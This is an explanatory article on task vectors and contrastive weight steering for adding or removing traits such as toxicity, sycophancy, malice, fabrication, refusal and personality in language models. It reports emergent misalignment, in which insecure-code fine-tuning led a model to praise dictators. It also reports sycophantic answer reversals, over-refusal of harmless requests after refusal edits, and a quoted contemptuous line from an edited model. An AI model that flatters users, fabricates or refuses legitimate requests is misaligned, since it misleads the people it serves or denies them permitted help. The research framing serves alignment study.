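# Weight arithmetic and task vectors for adding or subtracting behavioural traits in language models

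## What are task vectors, and how do they change a model's behaviour?

Weight arithmetic changes a neural network's behaviour by adding task vectors to its parameters or subtracting them. A task vector is the difference between a model's parameters after a round of training and before it. Adding the vector moves a model's behaviour towards what the training taught, and subtracting it moves the behaviour away. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) introduced the term in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* and tested the idea on image classifiers and small language models. Later work has applied the same arithmetic to character traits of chat assistants, such as flattery, fabrication and malice.

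### Basic terms

A model's weights are the numbers it uses to multiply and combine its inputs into an output. GPT-2 Large, a 2019 language model from OpenAI, has 774 million of them, and many current models have billions. Pre-training sets the weights by having the model predict very large amounts of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples and usually changes each weight only slightly.

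Full fine-tuning of a large model is expensive, so many developers train a LoRA adapter instead, which stores the update to a weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a full update has about 16.8 million entries, while factors of size 4,096 × 16 and 16 × 4,096 have 131,072 in total. Their product is the difference between the new matrix and the old one, so an adapter is a task vector in compressed form. Scaling the task vector means scaling this product, since doubling both factors would quadruple the update. Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing*, note that public repositories now hold large collections of task vectors in this form.

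Activation steering is the main alternative to editing weights. Activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes as it processes an input, so unlike weights, they differ from one input to the next. Steering adds a fixed vector to the activations while the model runs and leaves the weights unchanged. In *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026) build a steering vector by taking the difference between the average activations over responses that show a trait and the average over responses that lack it.

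*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) defines sycophancy as the tendency of language models to flatter and validate users instead of informing them. Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) summarises the original case, in which training on 6,000 examples of insecure code led a model to praise dictators and recommend crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code. Most of the effect disappeared when the experimenters presented the same code as material for a security course. A model organism is a model to which researchers have deliberately given an unwanted trait so that they can study it.

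### The definition, and an edit on three weights

Let θ_pre stand for the complete list of a pre-trained model's weights and θ_ft for the same list after fine-tuning. The task vector is

τ = θ_ft − θ_pre

where the subtraction runs entry by entry. To edit a model with weights θ, one adds a multiple of the vector:

θ_new = θ + λτ

λ is the scaling coefficient. If the model being edited is the original one and λ is 1, the edit gives θ_pre + (θ_ft − θ_pre) = θ_ft, which is the fine-tuned model. Values between 0 and 1 give points on the straight line between the original and fine-tuned models. Values above 1 go past the fine-tuned model along the same line, and negative values move from the original model in the opposite direction. Ilharco and colleagues chose λ by testing several values on data held out from training.

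A model with three weights can illustrate the procedure. Suppose it multiplies each weight by the matching number in its input and adds the results, and that a positive total produces a rude reply. Its original weights are (0.5, −1.2, 2.0). Fine-tuning on rude replies changes them to (0.8, −1.2, 1.6), so the task vector is (0.3, 0, −0.4). The table uses two inputs, a provocation (2, 1, 0) and an unrelated question (0, 1, 1) whose right answer is 0.8.

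| λ | Weights after the edit | Total on the provocation | Total on the unrelated question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.8, −1.2, 1.6) | 0.4 (rude) | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | (0.65, −1.2, 1.8) | 0.1 (rude) | 0.6 |
| 0 | (0.5, −1.2, 2.0) | −0.2 (polite) | 0.8 (correct) |
| −1 | (0.2, −1.2, 2.4) | −0.8 (polite) | 1.2 |

Subtracting the vector makes the model more firmly polite than it was at the start, although nobody trained it on polite replies. It also spoils the answer to the unrelated question, because fine-tuning had changed the third weight too, which affects that answer but not the response to the provocation. Experiments on task vectors therefore report measurements of both the target behaviour and a control task that the edit should not affect.

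The toy model is linear, so an equal step in the opposite direction has exactly the opposite effect. A real network has many layers of non-linear functions, so reversing a change to its weights is not guaranteed to reverse the change in its behaviour, and experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

### Addition, negation and analogy

Addition, one of three operations that Ilharco and colleagues tested, sums the task vectors of several fine-tuned models, τ_new = τ₁ + τ₂ + …, to get one model with all of their skills. They fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on eight classification tasks that ranged from satellite photographs to traffic signs. Models built from two of the vectors kept on average 98.9% of the accuracy of the two specialised models. With all eight vectors, the best model kept 91.2%, compared with 99.4% for one model trained on the eight tasks together,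 so addition avoided joint training but lost some accuracy. Addition also worked on text models that other people had trained. Among six fine-tuned versions of T5, a text-to-text model from Google, pairs of vectors kept on average 96.7% of the specialised performance.

Negation subtracts the task vector τ from a model's weights to try to remove a skill or habit. On the eight image tasks, subtracting each task's vector from the largest CLIP model cut average accuracy on that task from 64.8% to 19.0%. Accuracy on ImageNet, a general test of image recognition used as the control, fell from 75.5% to 72.9%. The researchers subtracted each vector at the greatest strength that preserved at least 95% of the original ImageNet accuracy. The drop in accuracy on the targeted task varied widely. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 76.4% to 2.7%, while accuracy on SUN397, a set of scene photographs,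 fell only from 68.3% to 50.8%.

Task analogies combine three task vectors to approximate a fourth. If task A is to B as C is to D, then τ_C + (τ_B − τ_A) should help with D. Ilharco and colleagues used this to classify Yelp reviews as positive or negative without any labelled Yelp reviews. They took the vector for classifying Amazon reviews, added a vector from training on unlabelled Yelp text, and subtracted one from training on unlabelled Amazon text. The smallest T5 model reached 89.9% accuracy, compared with 88.6% from training on Amazon labels alone and 91.1% from training on Yelp labels. For the largest T5 model, the gain over Amazon labels alone was 0.1 percentage points.

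Work on behavioural traits relies mostly on adding and subtracting task vectors. Researchers add a trait's vector to a normal model to create a model organism, which is a model deliberately given the trait for study. They subtract the vector to try to remove the trait from a model that has it.

### Shared architecture and shared ancestry

Subtracting weights entry by entry requires each position to have the same role in both models, so the models must have the same architecture, meaning the same layers with matrices of the same sizes. Ilharco and colleagues list this as a limitation and add that all their experiments used models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained model.

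Common ancestry matters because two models with the same architecture can arrange their contents differently. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, explain this through the hidden units in each layer, which pass numbers to the next layer. If one reorders the units in a layer, and reorders the weights leading into and out of them to match, the network still computes exactly the same function. A network with L hidden layers of n units each has (n!)^L such arrangements. Two models that started from different random numbers end up with unrelated arrangements, so weights at the same position in the two models have no particular connection. Fine-tuning tends to preserve the arrangement established in pre-training, so two models fine-tuned from the same one remain aligned.

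In *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models*, Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2025) found that task vectors had almost no effect when added to a model pre-trained differently from the one they came from. They fine-tuned a CLIP model to classify satellite photographs, then added its task vector to a second CLIP model with the same architecture but different pre-training data. The second model's accuracy rose from 49.4% to 49.6%, whereas fine-tuning it directly raised accuracy to 98.7%. Between two versions of T5, adding the task vector lowered the average over five language tasks from 43.5% to 42.1%, compared with 89.4% for direct fine-tuning.

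The vector still contained usable information. When Rinaldi and colleagues kept only the entries whose sign agreed with the second model's own task vector, accuracy on the satellite photographs rose to 95.1%. This filter is impractical because anyone who has the second model's own task vector doesn't need a foreign one, but an approximation that used one labelled example per class still reached 61.9%. *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training* (2026) presents a method for carrying vectors between models of different widths. In *Platonic Task Arithmetic*, Park and Cho (2026) record how fine-tuning changes one model's similarity scores between images and text labels, then compute an edit that produces the same changes in another model, without adding weights across models. Such an edit kept 74 to 80 percent of the gain available from the second model's own record.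 All of these methods require an extra step to translate the vector, and plain addition and subtraction still require models with a common ancestor.

### The toxicity experiment of 2022

The image results concern skills, but a smaller experiment in the same paper tests a behavioural trait, toxic language. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on the most toxic part of Civil Comments, a public dataset of online comments with toxicity scores from 0 to 1, using only comments that scored above 0.8. After five passes through the data, they computed the task vector and subtracted it from the original model.

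To test each model, the researchers generated 1,000 texts from the opening "I don't care if this is controversial", which they chose because it draws out toxic continuations. Detoxify, an automatic classifier, then marked each text as toxic or not. As the control task, they measured perplexity on Wikipedia articles, which is how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A perplexity of 16 corresponds roughly to a choice among 16 equally likely options, so lower is better, and a sharp rise means the model has become much worse at predicting ordinary text.

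| Model | Toxic outputs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 Large | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
| Original minus the task vector | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Original plus a random vector | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Gradient ascent on toxic comments | 0.0% | above 10 billion |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |

Fine-tuning on toxic comments raised the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 57%. Subtracting the resulting vector from the original model lowered the share from 4.8% to 0.8%, while perplexity rose from 16.4 to 16.9. The researchers tried subtracting the vector at strengths from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and reported the largest strength that kept perplexity within 0.5 of the original.

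The last three rows of the table are controls. The random vector had the same size as the task vector in every layer but pointed in an arbitrary direction, and it changed neither toxicity nor perplexity. This shows that GPT-2 became less toxic because of the direction learned in fine-tuning, and not merely because its weights were changed by that amount.

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to make the model worse at predicting the toxic comments. It eliminated toxic output but also destroyed the model's language, raising perplexity above ten billion. Perplexity has to be measured alongside toxicity because a model that writes gibberish passes a toxicity test. The negated task vector's perplexity was only 16.9, so gibberish doesn't explain its success. The comparison is weaker evidence that negation is the better method. In their image experiments, Ilharco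 and colleagues also tested models partway between the original and the gradient-ascent model, and these offered a better trade-off between forgetting and preserved accuracy than negated task vectors did.

The most obvious alternative to subtraction is to fine-tune the model on non-toxic comments, here those with toxicity scores below 0.2. This lowered toxic output to 1.8% at a perplexity of 17.2, both slightly worse than the results from subtraction. The benefit of subtraction therefore cannot come merely from exposure to more online comments.

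The effect was weaker in smaller models. Subtraction reduced toxic output from 4.3% to 1.8% on GPT-2 Medium, but only from 3.7% to 2.5% on GPT-2 Small. It also helped on a harder set of prompts, which other researchers had collected because they tend to provoke toxic text, but considerable toxicity remained even in the large model.

### From toxicity to the traits of chat models

Toxicity was a convenient first target. Every comment in Civil Comments came with a score, so the researchers could select their training text with a threshold, and they could use an existing classifier to score each output on its own. GPT-2 was also a plain text predictor, without the further training that turns such a model into an assistant with a consistent way of answering. A trait like sycophancy offers none of these conveniences. Whether a reply is sycophantic depends on what the user believes, what is true,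 and what the model would have told someone else.

Researchers also use "sycophancy" to refer to different behaviours. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses three benchmarks. The first measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, the second measures how often it echoes the user's stated opinion, and the third covers replies that protect the user's self-image in social and moral dilemmas. A model that shows one of these behaviours may not show the others. According to *PARROT* (2025), correlations between the separate sycophancy tests in one benchmark were below 0.3. An edit that stops a model from echoing opinions could therefore leave it just as ready to give up correct answers.

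The measures are also less settled. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites evidence that measured sycophancy changes substantially when the user's message is a question instead of an assertion. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025), a review of the field, found that only one study in its sample used human raters, who judged the models' overall performance, not their sycophancy. For misalignment, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) shows that two fine-tuned models can have the same overall rate of misaligned answers but misbehave in different ways, so a fall in that rate after an edit does not show what the edit removed.

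The 2022 paper gives another reason for doubt. Ilharco and colleagues observed that subtraction worked best where fine-tuning had produced a large gain, and they warned that it is harder to remove a behaviour that a model already shows strongly. GPT-2 Large wrote toxic text less than 5% of the time even when prompted to be controversial, so fine-tuning could change its behaviour a lot, and the vector had a clear direction. Sycophancy can be far more common in chat models. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* cites a test across ten models in which the bare question "are you sure?" reversed 46% of answers. If a model gives in that often before fine-tuning, training it to give in will change it less, and subtracting the resulting vector may work less well.

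The toxicity result also has not carried over evenly to larger models. *UniDetox* (Lu, Isonuma and colleagues, 2025) repeated the subtraction on three of them with a stricter measure, the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations was toxic. The researchers chose λ for each model under a limit on perplexity. Within that limit, the share fell from 78% to 58% for OPT-6.7B, while perplexity rose from 17.3 to 25.9. For Falcon-7B it fell from 60% to 52%, while perplexity tripled. For LLaMA2-7B it stayed at 58%. Stronger edits raised perplexity further, to 73 on LLaMA2-7B and 276 on Falcon-7B at λ = 0.14.

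Damirchi and colleagues also tested LLaMA-2-7B and found that the outcome depended on the kind of toxicity. Subtraction reduced the score on RealToxicityPrompts, the collection of provoking prompts from the 2022 tests, from 51.4 to 17.3. On ToxiGen, which consists of implicitly hostile statements about social groups, the score fell only from 79.1 to 73.1. The model's average on four tests of knowledge and reasoning dropped from 35.9 to 31.5. The researchers attribute the weak result to parts of the vector that are not specific to toxicity. Fine-tuning on toxic comments also teaches a model the style, topics and format of online comments, and subtraction removes these along with the toxicity.

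Perin and colleagues have since tested ordinary task vectors on chat models, using an automated judge to score each trait out of 100. Adding a sycophancy vector to Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct raised its sycophancy score from 3.6 to 89.6. To test subtraction, they first prompted the model to be sycophantic, which produced a score of 92.1. Subtracting the vector then reduced the score to 32.3. In the same test, subtracting a malice vector worked better, reducing the malice score from 95.4 to 8.6. However, adding the malice vector also lowered the model's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 77% to 60%.

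## How do two opposite fine-tunes give a vector for one trait?

A trait's task vector also carries the style, topics and format of the training examples. Contrastive weight steering is meant to separate the trait from these other features. It fine-tunes one copy of a model to show the trait and a second copy to show the opposite, then subtracts the second copy's weights from the first's. The difference is a contrastive weight vector, which one can add to a model or subtract from it like any task vector. Perin and colleagues, who benchmarked the method in 2026, credit it to Constanza Fierro and Fabien Roger. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (Liang, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) had already used the same subtraction for helpfulness and harmlessness.

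### The procedure

Perin and colleagues first generated two sets of replies for each trait, one showing it and one avoiding it. They paired each of 20 questions with five system prompts (standing instructions placed before a conversation) that induce the trait and five that suppress it. The model answered each of the resulting 200 prompts ten times, and an automated judge scored the replies from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. The researchers discarded incoherent replies and those that failed to show or avoid the trait as instructed.

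They then fine-tuned one copy of the model on each set. If θ₊ stands for the weights of the copy trained to show the trait and θ₋ for those of its opposite, the contrastive weight vector and the edit are

d = θ₊ − θ₋

θ_new = θ + λd

where λ is again the scaling coefficient. The original weights θ₀ do not appear in the formula for d, but both copies have to start from them so that their weights remain aligned.

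The right size for λ depends on how far training moved the weights. Perin and colleagues trained each copy for at most 100 steps at a low learning rate, which keeps the vector short. They tried eleven strengths from 1 to 20 and kept the one with the highest trait score among those with a coherence score of at least 70. The chosen strengths were 4 to 6 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 10 to 18 for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model from Alibaba. At these strengths, the edited weights lie far beyond those of either fine-tuned copy.

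### What cancels and what remains

Let τ₊ = θ₊ − θ₀ and τ₋ = θ₋ − θ₀ be the ordinary task vectors of the two copies. Suppose that both contain a shared part s, which holds the format, tone and dialogue style common to the two datasets, and that the trait part b has opposite signs:

τ₊ = s + b

τ₋ = s − b

τ₊ − τ₋ = 2b

The three-weight model from the previous section shows the benefit. Its original weights were (0.5, −1.2, 2.0), and fine-tuning on rude replies gave the task vector (0.3, 0, −0.4). Suppose fine-tuning on polite replies gives (−0.3, 0, −0.4). The shared part is (0, 0, −0.4), and the trait part is (0.3, 0, 0). Subtracting the polite vector from the rude one gives the contrastive vector, (0.6, 0, 0). As before, a positive total on the provocation produces a rude reply, and the right answer to the unrelated question is 0.8.

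| Edit | Weights | Total on the provocation | Total on the unrelated question |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.5, −1.2, 2.0) | −0.2 | 0.8 (correct) |
| Subtract the rude vector | (0.2, −1.2, 2.4) | −0.8 | 1.2 |
| Add the polite vector | (0.2, −1.2, 1.6) | −0.8 | 0.4 |
| Subtract half the contrastive vector | (0.2, −1.2, 2.0) | −0.8 | 0.8 (correct) |

All three edits make the model equally polite, but only the contrastive one leaves the unrelated answer alone.

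Any two vectors can be split this way, with s as half their sum and b as half their difference, so the algebra doesn't show that b is the trait. We have to assume that b contains the trait and nothing else. If the rude replies were also shorter than the polite ones, τ₊ would contain an extra part c for brevity, and the difference would be 2b + c. Let c be (0, 0.2, 0) in the toy model. Subtracting half the contrastive vector now gives weights of (0.2, −1.3, 2.0), a total of −0.9 on the provocation and a wrong answer of 0.7 on the unrelated question. The model looks more polite than before, but a seventh of the improvement comes from the difference in length. A difference in topic or difficulty between the datasets would also add an unwanted part to the vector.

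Researchers therefore try to make the two datasets alike in everything except the trait. In *C-ΔΘ*, Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) built vectors for refusing harmful requests by training both copies on the same requests, one with refusals as replies and the other with compliant phrases. *VSPO* (2026) describes a way to match the data more closely for activation steering, by having a stronger model rewrite the same reply towards each extreme. Perin and colleagues used the same questions on both sides, but their filter can leave the two sets mismatched. If a model won't give a malicious answer to a question even when told to, the filter removes that question from the malicious set only.

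The trait parts need not be equal in size either. If τ₊ = s + p and τ₋ = s − q, the difference is p + q. This helps with the weakness that Ilharco and colleagues found in ordinary negation. For a model that already flatters most users, p is small, but candid examples change the model a lot, so q is large and the difference still has a clear direction. The reverse is true for malice. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 0 for malice before any edit, so examples of kindness probably taught it little beyond the shared part, s.

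### How large is the shared part?

Liang and colleagues measured how close two opposite fine-tunes come to giving exactly opposite task vectors. They started with pairs of replies that people had labelled for helpfulness and harmlessness, and trained one copy of a model using direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the preferred reply in each pair. They trained a second copy with the labels swapped, so both copies saw the same text. The cosine between the two task vectors, which would be −1 if the vectors were exact opposites, ranged from −0.47 to −0.71 across three models.

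If the two vectors have the same length, then s and b are at right angles and the shared part makes up (1 + cosine)/2 of each vector's squared length. For the measured cosines, that share is between 14% and 27%. It could well be higher for ordinary fine-tuning on two sets of replies, because that teaches both copies the common format from the start. With swapped preference labels, the first training steps of the two copies are exact opposites, so any shared part has to develop later.

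Subtraction can also remove too much. Liang and colleagues repeated the exercise on Llama-3.1-8B using reinforcement learning, in which a separate reward model scores the replies. Across three random seeds, the average cosine between vectors was 0.93 for helpfulness and 0.87 for unhelpfulness, but only 0.26 for the contrastive vectors. Evidently, most of what the training runs shared was also shared by the two opposites, so subtraction removed it and left a difference that varied from run to run. The researchers suggest that noisy rewards are the cause. With direct preference optimisation, the contrastive vectors from different seeds agreed almost perfectly, at 0.999.

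Damirchi and colleagues look for shared content without training an opposite model. They take several task vectors, find the directions they share, and project each vector onto those directions to split it into a shared part and a unique part. This works only if the other tasks share the unwanted content.

### Choosing what to subtract

An opposite fine-tune is one of three natural choices for the model whose weights are subtracted from those of the trait fine-tune. Subtracting the original model's weights instead gives the ordinary task vector. The third choice, a neutral fine-tune trained on similar replies with no particular trait, lies between the other two.

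| Reference model | Resulting vector | What can remain besides the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | s + b | Everything else the trait data taught |
| Neutral fine-tune | b | Differences between the trait data and the neutral data |
| Opposite fine-tune | 2b | Differences between the two datasets, and habits specific to the opposite |

Fine-tuning the second model on the opposite trait gives the strongest signal, but requires deciding what the opposite is. A model trained against sycophancy could learn to state its honest view, or it could learn to contradict the user. If it learned to contradict, subtracting the vector to reduce flattery would also make the model argumentative. A neutral reference avoids this problem but gives a shorter vector. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses a neutral reference for activation steering, where the prompt for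 the contrasting replies only asks the model to be helpful. Neither Perin and colleagues nor Liang and colleagues include a neutral fine-tune in their comparisons, so its value for weight vectors is still debatable.

### Subtracting LoRA adapters

Most of these experiments train LoRA adapters. If BA is the product of an adapter's two factors, the contrastive update to a weight matrix is B₊A₊ − B₋A₋. Placing B₊ and −B₋ side by side and stacking A₊ on top of A₋ gives two new factors whose product is this difference. If each adapter has rank r, the new factors have an inner dimension of 2r, so the difference has rank at most 2r. Perin and colleagues used rank-32 adapters, so their contrastive update has rank at most 64.

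Subtracting the factors separately gives a different result:

(B₊ − B₋)(A₊ − A₋) = B₊A₊ − B₊A₋ − B₋A₊ + B₋A₋

The last term has the wrong sign, and the two middle terms mix factors from different adapters. Suppose the matrices are single numbers, with B₊ = 2, A₊ = 3, B₋ = 1 and A₋ = 4. The true difference is 6 − 4 = 2, but subtracting the factors before multiplying gives (2 − 1) × (3 − 4) = −1, which would push the model the wrong way.

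Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Composing Parameter-Efficient Modules with Arithmetic Operations*, point out that reversing the sign of both factors leaves an adapter unchanged, since (−B)(−A) = BA. They therefore reverse only B and add the A factors, which gives (B₊ − B₋)(A₊ + A₋). This restores the right signs but keeps the mixed terms, and in the example it gives 7. The result is about twice the correct difference when A₊ and A₋ are nearly equal, which is more likely if both adapters start from the same random A, as they did in most of Zhang and colleagues' experiments. Otherwise, the same position in two adapters may have unrelated roles, because, as *Merging LoRAs like Playing LEGO* (2024) notes, reordering the rows of A and the columns of B in the same way does not change their product.

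Software offers both exact and approximate versions of the subtraction. The default method in AdapterHub's *Merging Adapters* combines the factors separately, so weights of 1 and −1 produce the faulty subtraction above. The library can also combine the full products and then compress the result with singular value decomposition, which finds the closest matrix of a chosen rank. Hugging Face's *🤗 PEFT welcomes new merging methods* recommends starting with concatenation, the side-by-side construction, which behaves as if both adapters were active at their given weights. Concatenation is exact but makes a larger adapter, and compressing it back to rank r can discard part of the difference.

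### What the tests have compared

To show that the contrast itself is useful, an experiment has to compare the contrastive vector with a random vector of equal norm (length), each one-sided vector, and ordinary fine-tuning on the same data.

A random-vector control matters more here than in the 2022 toxicity experiment, because strengths of 4 to 18 can make an edit large enough to disrupt a model whatever the edit's direction. For a LoRA-based edit, the random vector should also have low rank. A rank-64 update to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix amplifies some input at least four times as much as ordinary random noise of the same norm, so ordinary noise would be too weak a control. Neither Perin and colleagues nor Kasliwal and colleagues lists a random weight vector among the baselines. Such a control can show whether an effect depends on the vector's direction. In *Contrastive Conceptor Activation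 Steering (COAST)* (2026), which edits activations rather than weights, contrastive steering raised a robot model's success rate by 16 percentage points, while steering in a random direction lowered it by 2.

Liang and colleagues compared contrastive vectors with one-sided vectors. On Llama-3.1-8B, automated preference models gave scores of 1.45 for helpfulness and 1.27 for harmlessness when the one-sided vectors were added, and 2.00 and 3.25 when the contrastive vectors were added. Contrastive vectors also scored higher on both traits in the other two models. However, the contrastive vectors were longer. At the cosines they measured, the difference between two vectors of equal length is 1.7 to 1.85 times as long as either one, so a larger change in the same direction might explain part of the gain.

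In their benchmark, Perin and colleagues tried both kinds of vector in the subtraction test described earlier, where a prompt first induces the trait. They tested malice, fabrication and sycophancy in two chat models, Llama and Qwen. Without an edit, Llama solved 77.1% of a set of school mathematics problems and Qwen solved 78.5%.

| Model and trait | Trait score, no edit | Task vector subtracted | Contrastive vector subtracted | Maths accuracy, task vector | Maths accuracy, contrastive vector |
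|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, malice | 95.4 | 8.6 | 1.6 | 75.9% | 77.2% |
| Llama, fabrication | 97.5 | 26.0 | 3.3 | 75.6% | 0.3% |
| Llama, sycophancy | 92.1 | 32.3 | 24.9 | 76.7% | 77.6% |
| Qwen, malice | 69.9 | 24.5 | 0.0 | 79.7% | 15.7% |
| Qwen, fabrication | 79.9 | 33.7 | 0.0 | 76.7% | 74.6% |
| Qwen, sycophancy | 64.7 | 10.5 | 5.8 | 79.8% | 80.4% |

The contrastive vector suppressed the trait further in all six cases, but in two of them it severely damaged the model's ability to solve maths problems. One of these, a Llama model, solved only 0.3% of the problems but still scored 64% on a multiple-choice knowledge test, down from 68%. Perhaps a model pushed hard away from fabrication stops giving definite written answers, which a multiple-choice test would not reveal. The researchers had also chosen each strength for adding the trait and then reversed its sign, so a weaker subtraction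 might have done less damage. When they added the vectors instead, the contrastive version produced the higher trait score in three of the six cases.

The benchmark doesn't isolate the effect of the contrast, because the training settings also differed between the two kinds of vector. The ordinary task vectors came from five passes through the data at five times the learning rate, and the researchers describe searching over strengths only for the contrastive ones.

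Kasliwal and colleagues come closest to comparing contrastive vectors with ordinary fine-tuning. They applied a contrastive refusal vector at several strengths to Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small Google chat model, and separately fine-tuned the same model on refusals alone. A useful edit makes the model refuse harmful requests more often without making it refuse harmless ones. The table shows results for two edits, one trained on requests for help with crimes and the other on requests for medical advice, which the dataset counts as harmful.

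| Model | Crime requests refused | Harmless requests refused (crime edit) | Medical requests refused | Harmless requests refused (medical edit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 34.8% | 0.4% | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| Contrastive, λ = 0.5 | 59.4% | 1.0% | 13.4% | 0.6% |
| Contrastive, λ = 1 | 83.6% | 2.2% | 47.2% | 4.2% |
| Contrastive, λ = 1.5 | 96.0% | 7.8% | 89.0% | 40.2% |
| Contrastive, λ = 2 | 99.2% | 42.0% | 99.0% | 89.2% |
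| Fine-tuned on refusals only | 99.8% | 57.0% | 99.4% | 83.4% |

Kasliwal and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuned model refused too much partly because it saw no examples of compliance to balance the refusals. Their results only weakly support this explanation. On medical requests, the fine-tuned model refused slightly more of the targeted requests than the model with the contrastive edit at λ = 2, and fewer harmless ones. The same was true for hate speech, where it refused 18.6% of harmless requests, compared with 23.8% for the contrastive edit at λ = 2.5. The contrastive vector did much better at lower strengths, but the researchers tested the refusal fine-tune only at full strength. Scaling down its task vector too might have given the same compromise with half the training.

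## Can personality traits be scaled, reversed and combined with weight vectors?

Personality allows a fuller test of weight arithmetic than refusal or malice does, because each trait has two ends and a model can show several traits at once. Psychologists often describe personality with the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. In *Personality Vector*, Sun, Baek and Kim (2025) built one task vector for the high end of each trait and another for the low end. They then scaled, added and subtracted the vectors, and moved them to other models. Scaling worked well and combination worked in part, but subtraction did not produce the opposite trait.

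### Ten fine-tunes and two measures

Sun and colleagues took their training data from Big5-Chat, a set of 100,000 dialogues with 10,000 for each of ten conditions, such as high extraversion or low openness. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each condition and subtracted the original weights from each copy, which gave ten ordinary task vectors rather than contrastive ones. They repeated the scaling and combination tests on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, but the figures below are for Llama unless stated otherwise.

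Their main measure was the Big Five Inventory, a 44-item questionnaire designed for people. Chat models often give unreliable answers to such questionnaires, so the researchers turned the items into interview questions and told the model to imagine being a real person. GPT-4o then rated the replies for each trait from 1 to 5. On a sample of 400 replies, its ratings correlated at 0.92 with those of ten human raters.

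| Trait | Low fine-tune | Original model | High fine-tune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 2.06 | 4.24 | 5.00 |
| Conscientiousness | 2.02 | 3.65 | 4.89 |
| Extraversion | 1.95 | 2.80 | 4.48 |
| Agreeableness | 1.33 | 4.24 | 4.69 |
| Neuroticism | 2.20 | 2.57 | 4.38 |

For the second measure, each model described itself in 300 words, and a text-analysis program counted words in categories that earlier research had linked to each trait. A trait's score is the unweighted average of five such categories. This measure is crude. The average for agreeableness, for example, includes both positive tone and negative emotion, which will tend to cancel.

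### Scaling a single trait

Sun and colleagues added each vector to the original model at twenty strengths, from λ = 0.1 to 2.0, which gave 200 edited models. The correlation between λ and the questionnaire score for the matching trait was above 0.9. Agreeableness scores ranged from 1.1 to 4.9, compared with 3.0 to 4.2 for NPTI, a method that amplifies or suppresses the activations of neurons linked to a trait. The training dialogues labelled each trait only as high or low, so the intermediate levels come entirely from the scaling.

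Traits continued to strengthen beyond λ = 1, where the edited model is the same as the fine-tuned one. The two agreeableness fine-tunes already scored near the ends of the questionnaire's scale, at 1.33 and 4.69, so raising λ further moved each score by only about 0.2 points. The change is clearer in the models' self-descriptions. At λ = 1, the low-agreeableness model wrote that it cared only about people who could help it reach its goal. At λ = 2, it wrote, "I'll use you to get ahead, then discard you like the trash you are".

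A correlation above 0.9 is possible even if the trait score levels off as λ increases. If a score rose in a straight line up to λ = 1 and then stayed flat, its correlation with λ over these twenty strengths would still be 0.88, or 0.97 with the low and high vectors on a single axis. The result therefore shows that a larger λ reliably gives more of the trait, but equal steps in λ may not produce equal changes in personality.

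*Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* (2024) had already used strengths above 1 to improve models trained on human preferences. Let θ₀ stand for the weights before that training and θ₁ for the weights after it. The method assumes that training covered a fraction γ of the straight line from θ₀ to some better model θ₂:

θ₁ = (1 − γ)θ₀ + γθ₂

Solving for θ₂ gives

θ₂ = θ₁ + α(θ₁ − θ₀), where α = 1/γ − 1

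This is the usual edit with λ = 1 + α. If training covered 80% of the distance, the right λ would be 1.25. The algebra doesn't guarantee that a better model lies on the line, so researchers have to test several values of α.

Scaling a single personality vector seems to do little harm to a model's other abilities. Scores on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, did not change notably up to λ = 2. The fine-tuned models' activations on school mathematics problems also stayed close to those of the original model. Similar activations don't guarantee equal accuracy, but this is an encouraging contrast with Perin and colleagues' malice vector, which made a model worse at such problems.

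An independent test found less reliable control. In *Fusian*, Chen and Pan (2026) tested personality vectors on Qwen3-14B using the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, which places people between opposite poles such as thinking and feeling. They requested a specific intensity, such as 70% extraverted, and compared it with the intensity measured from the model's questionnaire answers. Personality vectors missed the target by 11.4 percentage points on average. The correlation between requested and measured intensity averaged 0.62 across eight poles, ranging from 0.84 for both thinking and feeling to −0.15 for intuition.

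Chen and Pan also saved a LoRA adapter after every training step. Choosing the saved adapter with the score nearest to the target gave an average error of 10.2 points and a correlation of 0.69, so stopping training early worked slightly better than scaling the finished vector. Their own method trains a small network to mix several saved adapters for each target, which reduced the error to 6.8 points and raised the correlation to 0.88. However, they trained this network on the same questionnaire they used for the final comparison, which gives their method an advantage.

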